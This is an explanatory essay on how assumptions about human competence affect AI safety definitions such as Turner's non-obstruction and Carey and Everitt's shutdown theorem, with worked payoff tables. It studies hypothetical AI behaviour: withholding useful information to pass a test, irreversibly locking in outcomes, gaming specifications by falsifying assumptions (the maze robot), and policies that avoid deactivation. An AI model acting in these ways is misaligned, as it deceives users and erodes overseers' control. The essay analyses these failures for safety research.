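# Assuming the human is as well informed as the AI: human-competence assumptions and safety guarantees

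## What does a safety guarantee assume about the human?

In AI safety research, a competence assumption is a premise about how well people pursue their goals, on which a prediction or guarantee relies. Several proposed definitions of safe AI need one because they compare what people would achieve with an AI system switched on and off, which depends on what people would do in each case. If the assumption overstates people's knowledge or skill, the guarantee can fail for the system's actual users. But if it takes people exactly as they are, the same definition can require the AI to preserve their mistakes. Researchers have argued over this tradeoff since 2020, when Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed a property called non-obstruction.

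Driver-assistance software is an everyday example of this dependence. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to supervise it constantly and step in when the software can't handle a situation. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal collisions with enough data to work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these collisions, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 135 incidents with usable logs, 82 percent of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash. They had all passed the checks that Tesla then used to monitor driver engagement.

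The crash analysis can't settle whether Autopilot left drivers worse off than driving unaided, because gaps in Tesla's crash reporting make the true crash rate with the system engaged uncertain. But in those five seconds, the software's value depended on the driver looking up. Anyone who wants to certify such a system as harmless has to state how often drivers will look up.

### Non-obstruction

Turner's framework is a game between a human and an AI, drawn as a tree of moves that lead to outcomes. A *payoff function*, or goal, assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. The *human policy*, pol(P), is what the person would actually do in each situation if their goal were P. Turner describes it as the person's best plan for P, meaning the best plan they would come up with given their abilities, so it doesn't assume great skill.

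The *attainable utility* of P is the expected payoff, scored by P, when the person follows pol(P). It has one value with the AI on and another with it off. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if, for every P in S,

V(P, pol(P), AI on) ≥ V(P, pol(P), AI off)

where V stands for attainable utility and the AI's own policy is held fixed. In words, switching the AI on doesn't make the person worse off, whichever goal in S turns out to be theirs. P does two jobs in the formula: it scores the outcome, and through pol(P) it determines how the person behaves.

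Turner's definition doesn't count tiny losses as obstruction, and it measures attainable utility over a limited period such as a year. S excludes silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever switch on an AI, because any AI would obstruct them. The definition judges an AI by outcomes and ignores its intentions, so a friendly AI that accidentally sets off a catastrophe is obstructive. It also means that an AI that kills everyone is not obstructive if they were doomed with the AI off. Turner accepts these odd results, and asks for "off" to be read reasonably, as what people would achieve if they pursued their goals under their own power for a while.

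Turner's worked example is a small game about pancakes, donuts and dogs. The human moves first and chooses whether to switch the AI on. If the AI stays off, the human picks donuts or dogs, because pancakes are available only with the AI. If the AI is on, it picks one of the three and the game ends. The table gives illustrative numbers for three possible goals. Its last column adds an AI that is not in Turner's game, which makes all three outcomes available and lets the human choose.

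| The person's goal | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI picks dogs | AI hands over the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs 10, donuts 5, pancakes 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Donuts 10, dogs 5, pancakes 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Pancakes 10, donuts 5, dogs 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Every AI that makes the choice itself obstructs at least one of the three possible people. Choosing pancakes is very good for the third person but bad for the other two, choosing donuts is bad for the dog lover, and choosing dogs is bad for everyone except the dog lover. The AI follows the same fixed policy whichever person it faces, so once it is on, the outcome no longer depends on what the person wanted. Handing over the choice works for all three because the person's move still depends on their goal.

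Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, considers a whole set of goals because people can't write down the one they have. Even if engineers could give an AI any objective, they wouldn't know which to choose, and a powerful optimizer with a slightly wrong objective may be hard to shut down. Turner showed that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. An AI that is harmless across many goals would give engineers a chance to try again if they chose the wrong objective.

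The same dissertation presents an earlier method of his, attainable utility preservation, which makes an agent conservative by penalizing changes in what can still be achieved. Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that this method measures what the agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective. Human capability is not part of the measure. Non-obstruction instead measures what the person can achieve, which is what people care about, so it needs a description of the person.

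Turner also used it to explain why people would want *corrigibility*, the property that an AI lets people correct or stop it and does not manipulate them. He treats corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction, which is what people want. People act on their own goals, which the AI can't see directly, so the outcome is more likely to fit those goals if people keep some control than if it depends on the AI's policy alone. An AI can have either property without the other. One AI might be willing to accept correction but move so fast that nobody can correct it in time. Another might accept no corrections, but give people a large sum of money and shut itself off permanently, which would obstruct nobody as long as they spent the money in ways that served their goals.

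*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves a formal version of the link. A person is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing is worse than stopping. The theorem says that an AI is non-obstructive, across changes in the person's goals and behavior that preserve vigilance, exactly when it shuts down on request and ensures that the person is vigilant. This supports Turner's idea, but with the condition that the human is vigilant.

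Direct measures of corrigibility also depend on the human. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Turner scores an AI by how much a person's policy can influence the AI's later policy, counting only human policies that are "cognitively accessible" to that person. The same AI can therefore score as more corrigible when the person is smarter.

### Where the human policy enters

The term pol(P) appears on both sides of the inequality. It sets the *baseline* with the AI off, against which the guarantee compares everything else, and it also describes the human who reads the AI's advice, takes the wheel or presses the button when the AI is on. So changing only the human can change whether the AI meets the guarantee.

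Suppose that without the AI, the dog lover would muddle the options and end up with donuts. The baseline falls from 10 to 5, so the donut-picking AI no longer counts as obstructive, even though the AI itself hasn't changed. Now suppose instead that the dog lover thinks clearly without the AI, but is confused by a choice among three options and ends up with pancakes. The AI that hands over the choice, which was the best in the table, then scores 0 against a baseline of 10 and counts as obstructive.

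Overrating the person therefore has opposite effects on the two sides of the inequality. In the baseline, it makes the AI's task too hard, because the AI has to match a performance the person would never have managed. It makes the task too easy on the other side, where the calculation assumes the person will make good use of whatever the AI provides. A single optimistic assumption about people usually has both effects.

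A person's competence measured without the AI also can't be assumed to stay the same when they use it. In medicine, AI can change how well people perform. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI support greatly improved decisions while incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. A second review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases, so these aren't estimates for a working clinic, but a radiologist's unaided record would have been a poor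 guide to their performance with the AI.

Carey and Everitt's formalism pairs each change in what the person wants with a separately specified change in what the person does, so the person's behavior doesn't have to follow sensibly from the goal. Someone who comes to like a chatbot might stop asking it to shut down, or might just pay less attention to it. Their baseline also differs from Turner's, because they compare against shutting down an AI that has already been acting. By then the AI may have made itself indispensable, in which case shutdown is a bad option and the AI passes the test easily.

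### Three ways of falling short

People can do badly by their own goals for at least three reasons, and the remedies differ.

In the simplest case, the person wants the right thing and would act well, but doesn't know some fact that matters. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In a group of 55 crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without realizing it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Most of those cars crashed within five seconds.

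Poor execution means failing to act on what one knows and wants. A driver may know that the software misses things, want to get home alive, and look at a phone anyway. Many of the frontal collisions fit this description, though no one can tell from the logs whether a driver was careless or had trusted the car too much.

Crash logs contain little evidence about mistaken goals, where a person competently pursues something they don't truly want. In Turner's notation, the true goal is P, but pol(P) is a plan for Q, perhaps because P and Q look alike until it's too late to switch. For example, someone might work for years toward a promotion and find on getting it that they had wanted the respect and not the job. Knowing more about how to get promoted would only have led them to the same disappointment sooner.

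Two idealizations recur in the theory, covering different parts of this list. The *informed-human assumption* is that people know everything the AI knows. It rules out gaps in knowledge, at least relative to the AI, but may leave the other two failings untouched. The *correct-goal assumption* is that people never aim at a goal that is not truly theirs. Someone could satisfy it and still know very little. Even together, the two assumptions allow for poor execution, so a theorist who wants to exclude it must also assume that people act rationally, or nearly so.

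Such premises appeal to theorists partly for mathematical reasons. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the standard assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to help a person, both share one utility function, and only the person knows it. This model builds in the correct-goal assumption. If the person can't be wrong about the goal, the robot only has to learn it. Carey and Everitt note that the best-known model of an off switch allowed only rational or "Boltzmann-rational" humans. Boltzmann-rational people make mistakes but choose an option less often the worse it is. Other theorists simplify to shape the AI's incentives. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives the AI a deliberately simple model of human decision making, chosen to steer the AI toward the right behavior.

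There is also a moral, or nearly moral, reason to presume that people mean what they say, which is that doing so respects their choices. An AI that treats people's choices as errors has an excuse to overrule them, and Carey and Everitt warn that assistance-game agents may ignore instructions from a less rational human. But an AI can also respect people's choices while allowing for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham work through a case in which a robot expects its user to make a mistake 10% of the time. With their example settings, the robot waits for the order and one confirmation, then obeys. Their robot also offers many options, but not an overwhelming number, because people who make mistakes can do worse when they have very many options.

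The last reason is that nobody has a good model of human error to replace the idealizations. Turner granted that no one could work out pol(P) for a real person, but he didn't think this hurt his proposal, because he meant non-obstruction as a way to think about what corrigibility is for, not as a rule for an AI to compute. Heitzig and Potham do want an AI to compute something similar. Their robot uses a model of how people would behave under each of a wide range of goals to estimate how reliably they could attain each one, and it favors actions that keep their power to attain these goals high. An error in the human model then affects what the robot does, as well as what a theorist concludes about it. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and that the resulting "wishful thinking" is a particular danger in the model of human behavior.

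## What goes wrong if the AI takes people as they are?

A theorist can avoid idealizing humans by trying to predict what people would really do, including their mistakes. In Turner's inequality, pol(P) then contains every error that a person with goal P would make, and the baseline reflects how those errors turn out with the AI off. The alignment researcher Joe Collman argued that an AI held to such a baseline would preserve the errors. This argument is a reason to assume that people are better informed than they are, as Collman was the first to suggest.

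### Spikes in the default outcome

Turner drew attainable utility as a graph, with possible goals along the bottom and a line showing how well people could achieve each one. With the AI off, the line was nearly flat, because people can make decent progress on most goals if they try. Switching on a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a powerful AI with a foolish objective, would produce a tall *spike* at the goal of having many paperclips and leave almost no attainable utility for other goals. A spike is a goal, or narrow set of goals, with far higher attainable utility than similar goals, and Turner wanted AI systems that don't create them.

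Collman thought the spikes would be there before anyone switched on the AI, because people won't stay equally weak at everything. They will probably become very good at reshaping the world, partly by using other AI systems, and may then aim that power at the wrong target. He argued that if the default line were flat, there would be little to worry about.

In his account, a spike forms when people narrow down their goals too early. They start with a broad range of things they might want, conclude that their true goals lie in a smaller range, and optimize hard for that range, neglecting whatever seems not to matter. Suppose nearly every goal in the smaller range gives some weight to wilderness, but one gives it none. Paving over the wilderness can be the best plan for that one goal. People who follow that plan may discover afterward that they did care about wilderness.

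Each point on Turner's graph shows how well a person with a different goal would fare. If people with goals A, B and C would all make mistakes that lead to the world that is ideal for A, then A scores very well while B and C score badly. The graph can therefore have a high peak at A even if hardly anyone has that goal.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) gives this worry some independent support. It argues that most of the value humanity could achieve lies in a narrow range of futures. It treats a future's value as the product of many factors, so one bad factor can spoil an otherwise excellent world, and small shortfalls compound. If ten factors each reach 90 percent, the product is about 35 percent. In one of the essay's examples, a hundred billion happy, free people live at peace but could still lose much of what was possible by misjudging how to treat digital beings, and they might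 all approve of the result. Early decisions about settling space could also fix the use of nearly all the resources humanity will ever have, which would make a mistake hard to reverse. The essay offers a philosophical argument about how much value a near miss would lose. Collman's critique also depends on how often people would commit themselves to a flawed plan with the AI off, which the essay doesn't establish.

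### The 80s utopia

Collman's main example is deliberately silly. With the AI off, people accidentally release another system too early, which turns the world into a paradise for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. This is good for anyone whose true goal is such a paradise and bad for everyone else. The table puts invented numbers on his example.

| What happens | Value for the 80s goal | Value for each of nine other goals |
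|---|---|---|
| AI off: people blunder into the 80s utopia | 100 | 10 |
| AI on: it locks in a more broadly pleasant 80s utopia | 100 | 20 |
| AI on: it helps people reflect before they commit | 99 | 80 |

Almost anyone would choose the last row. Reflection lowers the score for the 80s goal by one point, because the best possible 80s utopia needs an early start. Under a strict reading of Turner's inequality, that loss makes the AI in the last row obstructive, while the AI that locks in the 80s utopia passes. A broad S, the set of goals the guarantee covers, includes the 80s utopia because a person could conceivably want it. A spike at paperclips would not cause this problem, because S can leave paperclips out.

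The locking in happens because, as Turner noted, the inequality should hold at every point after people switch the AI on, not only at the start. If the AI merely steered toward the 80s utopia and people began to regret it after some years, they would then do better on the nine other goals with the AI off. An AI that kept steering would be obstructing them, and one that let them change course would break its original commitment to the 80s goal. The AI can avoid both failures by doing something irreversible early, while people are still heading for their mistake and switching it off wouldn't help them with any goal. It would therefore close off the better option because it predicted that people would come to prefer it.

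An AI that did nothing would also satisfy the rule. If designers ask the AI to do as much good as it can within the rule, it has reason to lock in the utopia, because doing so gives the nine other goals 20 instead of 10. The AI doesn't help people avoid the mistake in either case.

Turner found the scenario strange because it required humanity to handle AI well enough to avoid outright catastrophe, yet end up with 80s hair whatever it valued. Collman granted that a single spike affecting all of S was unlikely, but he expected many narrow ones, each to the detriment of a small group of similar goals.

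### Two goals that look alike

Collman's more realistic example has two goals, P and Q. People can't yet tell them apart, so a person acts the same way whichever goal they really have, and some of the consequences may be permanent. Their current plan is ideal for Q but achieves only 40 percent of what is possible for P. The AI knows of another plan that works 99 percent as well for Q and much better for P. He gave no figure for P under this plan, so I assume 90 percent.

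People who can't tell which goal is theirs would want to hear about that plan. Switching to it loses them 1 point if their true goal is Q and gains them 50 if it is P, so switching has the higher expected score unless they are more than about 98 percent sure of Q. Once the AI tells them about the plan, they will probably switch.

Under the strict rule, the AI's good advice counts as obstructing a person whose true goal is Q, because they could have had 100 with the AI off and get 99 with it on. If the AI keeps quiet, everyone carries on with the current plan, attainable utility stays at 100 for Q and 40 for P, and the AI passes the test. Any process that selects AI systems for passing will therefore favor those that withhold information whenever it might lead people to hedge.

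This happens because the inequality must hold for each goal separately, and reducing risk doesn't count as a benefit. By the same logic, nobody could tell a homeowner about fire insurance, because a homeowner whose house never burns down has lost the premium. Carey and Everitt's formal version has the same structure, since it requires the AI's policy to do at least as well as shutdown for every utility function on a list.

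A generous AI might avoid the problem by making up the lost point in some other way. For instance, Turner's AI that hands out money and shuts itself off could help both a person with goal P and a person with the opposite goal. Collman answered that money helps only people who use it reasonably well. Suppose the person with the opposite goal relies on software with a hidden bug that drops the minus sign, so that it pushes toward P. Extra money would then make things worse for them. The AI could advise everyone to wait and look for the bug, but a person who does want P would lose time for nothing. Collman thought this case would go away if the rule allowed small losses or if the AI could compensate for the delay, but he expected other cases to be harder.

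### Only Pareto improvements

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Non-obstruction carries this idea over from people to goals, and Collman objected to it whatever the baseline. Write the effect of an AI on all the goals in S as a list. The rule accepts

(+1, 0, ..., 0)

which is a tiny gain for one goal, and rejects

(-1, +10, ..., +10)

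which is a tiny loss for one goal and a large gain for all the others. With ten goals in S, the totals are +1 and +89. Collman thought that giving an AI an incentive to prefer the +1 was asking for trouble.

A ban on losses makes more sense in economics, where a real person bears each loss. In Turner's model, only one goal in S is the person's, and the rest are guesses about what that goal might be. Protecting every goal in S equally can leave the person much worse off for the sake of goals that nobody has.

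However, letting an AI trade one goal against another also causes problems. Collman first suggested maximizing total attainable utility across S, but later withdrew the suggestion because it looked nothing like corrigibility. An AI that maximizes a total can sacrifice any single goal, including the person's real one, if the others gain enough. Someone also has to decide how much weight each goal gets. A rule that allows only Pareto improvements needs no weights, which is useful when people don't trust the AI's judgment about what they want.

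Turner agreed that non-obstruction would preserve the tops of any spikes that already existed. He also agreed that designers could and should do better, for example by building AI that gives people more power to pursue many goals. But he doubted that human efforts would produce such spikes by default.

### Is the default really so uneven?

Turner expected people to find reasonable ways to pursue different goals, relying partly on the strategy-stealing assumption. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained this assumption in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it.

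Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Imagine the humans as 99 groups that each control 1 percent and can copy whatever the AI does. No group is at a disadvantage, so each can expect to win the same share of influence as the AI, and humanity keeps 99 percent. Making money is the easiest strategy to copy, because an aligned AI can do whatever the unaligned one does and direct the proceeds to humans.

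If this holds, Turner's line should be fairly level, because money and allies are useful for almost any goal. A person who wanted to preserve wilderness would have roughly the same prospects as one who wanted an 80s utopia.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is really true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on while looking for exceptions. He lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which would create spikes. If people learn to build smart AIs but can't align them, and those AIs inevitably try to make paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for people who want paperclips. Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle values. Groups whose goals are easy to state formally may also coordinate more easily.

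Even without these exceptions, the assumption is about gaining influence, while Collman worried about how people would use it. In his 80s example, people have plenty of power and commit it too early. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the user's goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. He added that people may fail to copy a subtle strategy because they can't understand it. Christiano worried that people might put an unaligned AI in charge of what they own because it seemed sensible at the time, and said this probably belonged on his list.

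Another participant in the debate suggested that people might be equally likely to miss any goal they pursue, in which case the line would be lower but still flat. Collman replied that this would take a remarkable coincidence. A person pursuing A might end up with B and get 70 percent of the value they wanted, but nothing ensures that a person pursuing B would also lose 30 percent.

Turner also questioned the baseline. He preferred to compare the AI with an ordinary state of affairs, such as the early 21st century. Someone could produce a spike by assuming that people who leave this AI off will switch on a different and disastrous one, but he thought that was a poor comparison. In his example, companies deploy one system after another to maximize ad clicks, and each slightly reduces what people can achieve for themselves. A weak but helpful AI then passes the test easily because things are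 already so bad. The test would include the accumulated damage if the baseline came from before the first of these systems.

Collman didn't think a calmer baseline would solve the problem. A world in which no powerful optimizer ever exists is much harder to define than "this system is off." Other people will also keep building AI systems. If one of those systems irreversibly remakes the world for a narrow goal, a spike exists from then on, and a non-obstructive AI has to uphold it or shut down, even if it has the power to undo the change. He said designers who want to beat some moderate, level standard should state that standard directly.

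Turner never meant an AI to compute this inequality, so no AI would be searching for ways to satisfy it. This weakens the prediction that an AI would lock in an 80s utopia. The two-goal case still counts against non-obstruction as an account of what people want from corrigibility, because most people would want a corrigible AI to tell them about the better plan.

### How large a loss to forgive

Turner and Collman agreed that the problem was real and that a small margin would fix the likely cases. Turner's original definition already allowed tiny losses but gave no figure. The version they settled on requires that, for every goal in S, attainable utility with the AI on be at least some percentage, for example 98, of what it would be with the AI off. Collman mainly wanted to leave room for long reflection. He guessed that even a few thousand years of thought would reduce what humanity could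 achieve by less than 2 percent. In the 80s example, the AI that helps people reflect now passes with its 99.

The next table applies the margin to the two-goal case and adds a plan that costs Q a little more.

| What the AI does | Value for Q | Value for P | No loss allowed | 98 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 100 | 40 | Passes | Passes |
| Describes a plan that costs Q 1 percent | 99 | 90 | Fails | Passes |
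| Describes a plan that costs Q 5 percent | 95 | 90 | Fails | Fails |

The 5 percent plan is still a good bet because it gains ten times as much for P as it loses for Q. People should take it unless they are more than about 91 percent sure of Q. The margin rules it out because only the size of the loss counts. Saying nothing also passes in both versions, so the margin allows some useful advice but never requires the AI to give any.

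Collman wanted a formula for the right margin for any given set of goals, but he didn't have one. A percentage also depends on where the scale starts, and Carey and Everitt note that anyone can shift a utility function to put zero at any level. The shift doesn't affect how "on" compares with "off", but if we add 1,000 to every score for Q, the fall from 100 to 95 becomes a fall from 1,100 to 1,095, which is well within the margin.

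Someone therefore has to fix the zero point. Forethought sets it at near-term extinction. On that scale, losing 2 percent of a future's value is as bad as accepting a 2 percent chance of extinction to keep the rest, and few people would call that a small loss. Small losses can also accumulate. If people switch on 35 systems in turn, and each reduces what is left of the same goal's value by the full 2 percent, less than half remains. Measuring against Turner's fixed historical baseline would reveal that total loss, but comparing each new system only with what would happen if it stayed off would not.

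### A better-informed baseline

Collman's other proposal changed the baseline. He suspected that most of the trouble came from the AI knowing more than the people it was helping. He therefore suggested that for each goal in S, the AI should do no worse than people would have done with the AI off and all of its knowledge in their heads:

V(P, pol(P), AI on) ≥ V(P, pol(P given everything the AI knows), AI off)

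Only the person on the right-hand side has changed. In the two-goal case, informed people would realize that P and Q are different goals and would know about the compromise plan. If the AI couldn't tell which goal was theirs, they couldn't either, so they would choose the compromise without help. The baseline becomes 99 for Q and 90 for P. An AI that describes the plan to real people meets both baselines. An AI that says nothing leaves P at 40 against a baseline of 90, so it counts as obstructive. The 5 percent plan is also acceptable if it is the best compromise available, because the baseline for Q then falls to 95.

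The proposal was meant to remove the AI's incentive to hide information from people who might change their minds. Collman hoped it might also smooth out spikes, since people who could foresee regretting an 80s utopia would be less likely to rush into one. He called the idea a bit patchy from the start and soon turned against it because real people don't have the AI's knowledge.

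## Why does assuming a better-informed human undo the guarantee?

Collman had hoped that an AI would stop preserving people's mistakes if it assumed they knew everything it knew. He came to think that such an AI could ignore their mistakes instead. It could choose a policy that helps very able people and ruins everyone else and still pass the non-obstruction test, because the test would measure the policy's effect on imaginary people who know everything the AI knows.

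### The knife-edge

The argument starts with an AI policy, described by Collman, whose effects depend on how well people act. If people follow a plan that serves their goal P well, the AI leaves them better able to achieve P. If they follow a worse plan, the consequences can be arbitrarily bad.

Whether this AI counts as non-obstructive depends on whose plan is used as pol(P) in the inequality. For a real person, attainable utility is an average over the good and bad branches, weighted by how likely the person is to end up in each, so a disaster in the bad branch lowers the average. Someone who always acts well has zero probability of entering the bad branch, so the AI gets the same score whether a mistake would do minor harm or kill everyone.

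The inequality does not ensure that people who are almost as able as the AI assumes will get almost what it predicts. They can still lose everything by making a single disastrous mistake. Collman concluded that once the assumed standard is high, people who fall short of it have no guarantee.

He pictured people on a knife-edge between chasms. The AI is free to put them there, and to "blame" them for falling, without any ill will. Handrails, waiting periods and second opinions take time or resources, and they help only when someone makes a mistake. An AI that predicts no mistakes and maximizes predicted payoff will therefore leave them out.

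Heitzig and Potham describe a mild version of this. They compare their measure of human power with an older one called empowerment, which is the most that a person's choice of action could reveal about the resulting state of the world. Empowerment suits fully rational people. A robot that maximized it would offer people as many options as possible, but it would have no reason to ask them to confirm an order, because it wouldn't allow for their mistakes.

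Their own robot limits the menu according to how rational it thinks the person is. In their model, a Boltzmann-rational person picks one of k options, each leading to a different outcome. The best number of options is about

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want, and ζ measures how strongly the robot prefers a few reliable options to many unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. The formula then gives about 19 options for a person with β = 3 and about 147 for a person with β = 5.

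Suppose the robot believes that β is 5 when it is really 3. Because it overestimates the person, it offers 147 options and expects the person to get what they want about half the time. In the same model, the person would actually succeed about 12 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent if the robot had offered 19.

The same belief about people can lead to worse harms than a crowded menu. Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal proof, that their robot would give people the means to harm themselves only if it believed they most probably wouldn't harm themselves. If the robot overrated its users, it would hand over dangerous equipment too readily.

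### Making the assumption false

Engineers who generate control software automatically face a related problem. They often write a specification of the form "if the surroundings behave like this, the system will achieve that," and a program searches for a strategy that satisfies it. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so the system can satisfy its specification by stopping the surroundings from behaving as assumed. Researchers in the field compare this to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

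Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a maze of two rows and three columns. The controlled robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The designers assume the other robot will keep returning to the other two corners. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so both robots have to change rows in the middle column. A sensible strategy for the controlled robot is to let the other robot pass and then cross.

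A widely used tool called slugs produced a different strategy. Once the other robot has moved to the upper row, the controlled robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can then never return to that corner, so the assumption about it is false and the specification holds, even though the controlled robot has stopped doing its job. Majumdar and colleagues write that such strategies are "not a theoretical curiosity" and that tools regularly produce them.

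Their remedy also requires the system to always leave its surroundings able to behave as assumed. If an AI's guarantee covers only competent people, a similar requirement would forbid the AI from making people less competent, for instance by letting their skills decay until the guarantee no longer applies to them.

This remedy wouldn't solve Collman's problem. It relies on the other robot doing its part unless someone prevents it, but people can lack the AI's knowledge even if nobody took it from them. An AI can plan as if its users had that knowledge without interfering with anyone, and the plan can still ruin them.

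### A gift that backfires

Collman's case of the hidden software bug is another example. A gift of money works against a person who wants the opposite of P, because an absolute value somewhere in the code turns −5 into 5.

Suppose that in this case, with the AI off, the person has a small budget and moves the world one unit in the wrong direction, for a score of −1. The gift makes their budget ten times larger, so they score −10. A person who knew everything the AI knows would have fixed the bug, and would score 1 without the gift and 10 with it. The gift therefore obstructs the real person, but an AI that assumes the person is informed will count it as a large benefit.

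Such an AI also has no reason to mention the bug, or anything else, because it assumes the person already knows. In the case of the two goals that look alike, it could keep quiet about the better plan and still pass, since it would predict that people would find the plan themselves. Collman proposed the assumption to remove an AI's incentive to hide information, but an AI that applies it to the people it is helping also loses its incentive to share information.

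Turner replied that people can of course act against their own interests. He had offered the gift as an example of how one AI could serve opposite goals, and hadn't claimed it would work for every human policy. Collman accepted that his counterexample missed that point. The counterexample still shows how much the gift's usefulness depends on what the recipient knows.

### Harmless to a superintelligence

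Turner pointed out that the spikes in his graph depend on the human policy as well as on the AI's. In a more extreme case, where people were far beyond superintelligent, switching on a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might not matter much to them, because it couldn't outwit them and they could achieve most goals about as well as before.

Turner meant this as a point in favor of his framework, which takes human ability into account. But an AI that idealized people's abilities would count the paperclip maximizer as harmless, or nearly so, even though the maximizer would be just as deadly to real people.

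Assuming that people know everything an AI knows doesn't assume away all of the danger, because they would still lack its speed and its factories. Someone who understood each step of its plan might still be unable to stop it. The assumption hides only the danger that comes from ignorance. If a paperclip maximizer had to deceive its operators for a year before it could act openly, operators who knew its plans would switch it off on the first day, and the calculation would show almost no loss. But if it could overpower even operators who knew its plans, the calculation would still show a disaster.

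### Four ways to place the assumption

A theorist can idealize the person on either side of the inequality, on both or on neither, and the results differ a great deal.

In an example with invented payoffs, someone who manages their own savings can use one of two AI tools. The simple tool compares funds and explains the fees. The powerful tool trades with borrowed money and usually does very well, but it sometimes builds up a position that will ruin the user unless they notice and cancel it.

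| | AI off | Simple tool | Powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Informed person | 80 | 85 | 100 |

The informed person knows everything the AI knows, so they invest better even without a tool and always notice the hazard. The real person notices it with probability 0.9. They gain 100 if they do and lose 1,000 if they don't, so their expected payoff with the powerful tool is

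0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

The next table shows the test results for each placement of the assumption. A tool passes if its predicted payoff is at least as high as the baseline.

| Where the test assumes an informed person | Baseline | Simple tool | Powerful tool | Tools that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50 | 60 | −10 | Simple only |
| With the AI on and off | 80 | 85 | 100 | Both |
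| Only with the AI off | 80 | 60 | −10 | Neither |
| Only with the AI on | 50 | 85 | 100 | Both |

With the real person in both places, the test correctly permits the tool that helps and rejects the one that does harm. In this example, the person's mistakes with the AI off don't create any spikes, so using the real person in the test causes no problems.

With an informed person in both places, the powerful tool passes, and an AI that picks the highest predicted payoff will choose it over the simple one. The AI predicts a gain of 20 points over the baseline, but the real person's expected payoff falls by 60, from 50 to −10. A short trial might not reveal the problem, because nine users in ten do very well. If ten people each used the tool once, there would be about a 35 percent chance that all of them noticed the hazard.

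If the informed person appears only in the baseline, no option passes. Both tools leave the real person below 80, and leaving the AI off gives them 50. The 98 percent margin doesn't help, since it lowers the threshold only to 78.4. This is a strange result for a test of whether an AI does harm. Turner's original inequality always permits an AI that does nothing, but under this rule even that fails, so someone has to decide separately what the AI should do when every option fails.

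An AI could meet the higher baseline by helping the real person learn more of what the informed person knows. If the powerful tool came with warnings that let the person notice the hazard 98.2 percent of the time, their expected payoff would reach 80 and the tool would pass. The baseline-only version therefore favors AI systems that share what they know, as Collman wanted, but it requires a great deal of them.

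The most lenient version of the test assumes an informed person only when the AI is on. It compares a real person's performance without the AI to an informed person's performance with it, so the difference between the two people counts as a benefit of the AI. A tool that lowered an informed person's payoff from 80 to 55 would still pass, because 55 is more than the 50 a real person gets alone.

Collman's wording suggests the baseline-only version, since it gave people the AI's knowledge only with the AI off. His later objection, however, was about an AI that assumes an unrealistically able human policy and then takes actions that are arbitrarily bad for people who don't perform that well. That can happen only if the rule idealizes the person using the AI, and he most likely had in mind an idealized person both with the AI on and with it off. The rule as he first worded it therefore avoids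 the knife-edge, but it is so strict that it may leave no permitted action.

Collman also saw a difficulty with the baseline. For the assumption to be true, people would have to know everything the AI knows even with the AI off, which he called a high bar. He thought that any assumption of this kind avoids serious new problems only if it is true. Another participant in the debate had suggested that people could tell the AI that their goals weren't on a spike. Collman thought this would be even harder to make true, because it amounts to saying that people never aim at the wrong target.

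It is also hard to say what a cautious assumption about people would be, because their abilities affect both sides of the inequality. Turner listed as an open question whether someone could prove that an AI is very probably non-obstructive, given conservative assumptions about how smart people are. Assuming that people are less able than they seem is conservative when the AI is on, but when it is off, the same assumption lowers the baseline and makes the test easier. Being cautious on both sides means underrating people who have the AI and overrating people who don't, which makes the test even harder than the baseline-only version that nothing passed.

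### The price of covering more people

A competence assumption can also be expressed as a set H of the human policies that a guarantee covers. The guarantee permits an AI policy only if it is non-obstructive with every human policy in H. The more competence the assumption requires of people, the smaller H is.

Adding members to H adds conditions that the AI has to meet and takes none away. Any AI policy that meets the conditions for a larger set also meets them for a smaller set inside it. In symbols, where A(H) is the set of permitted AI policies,

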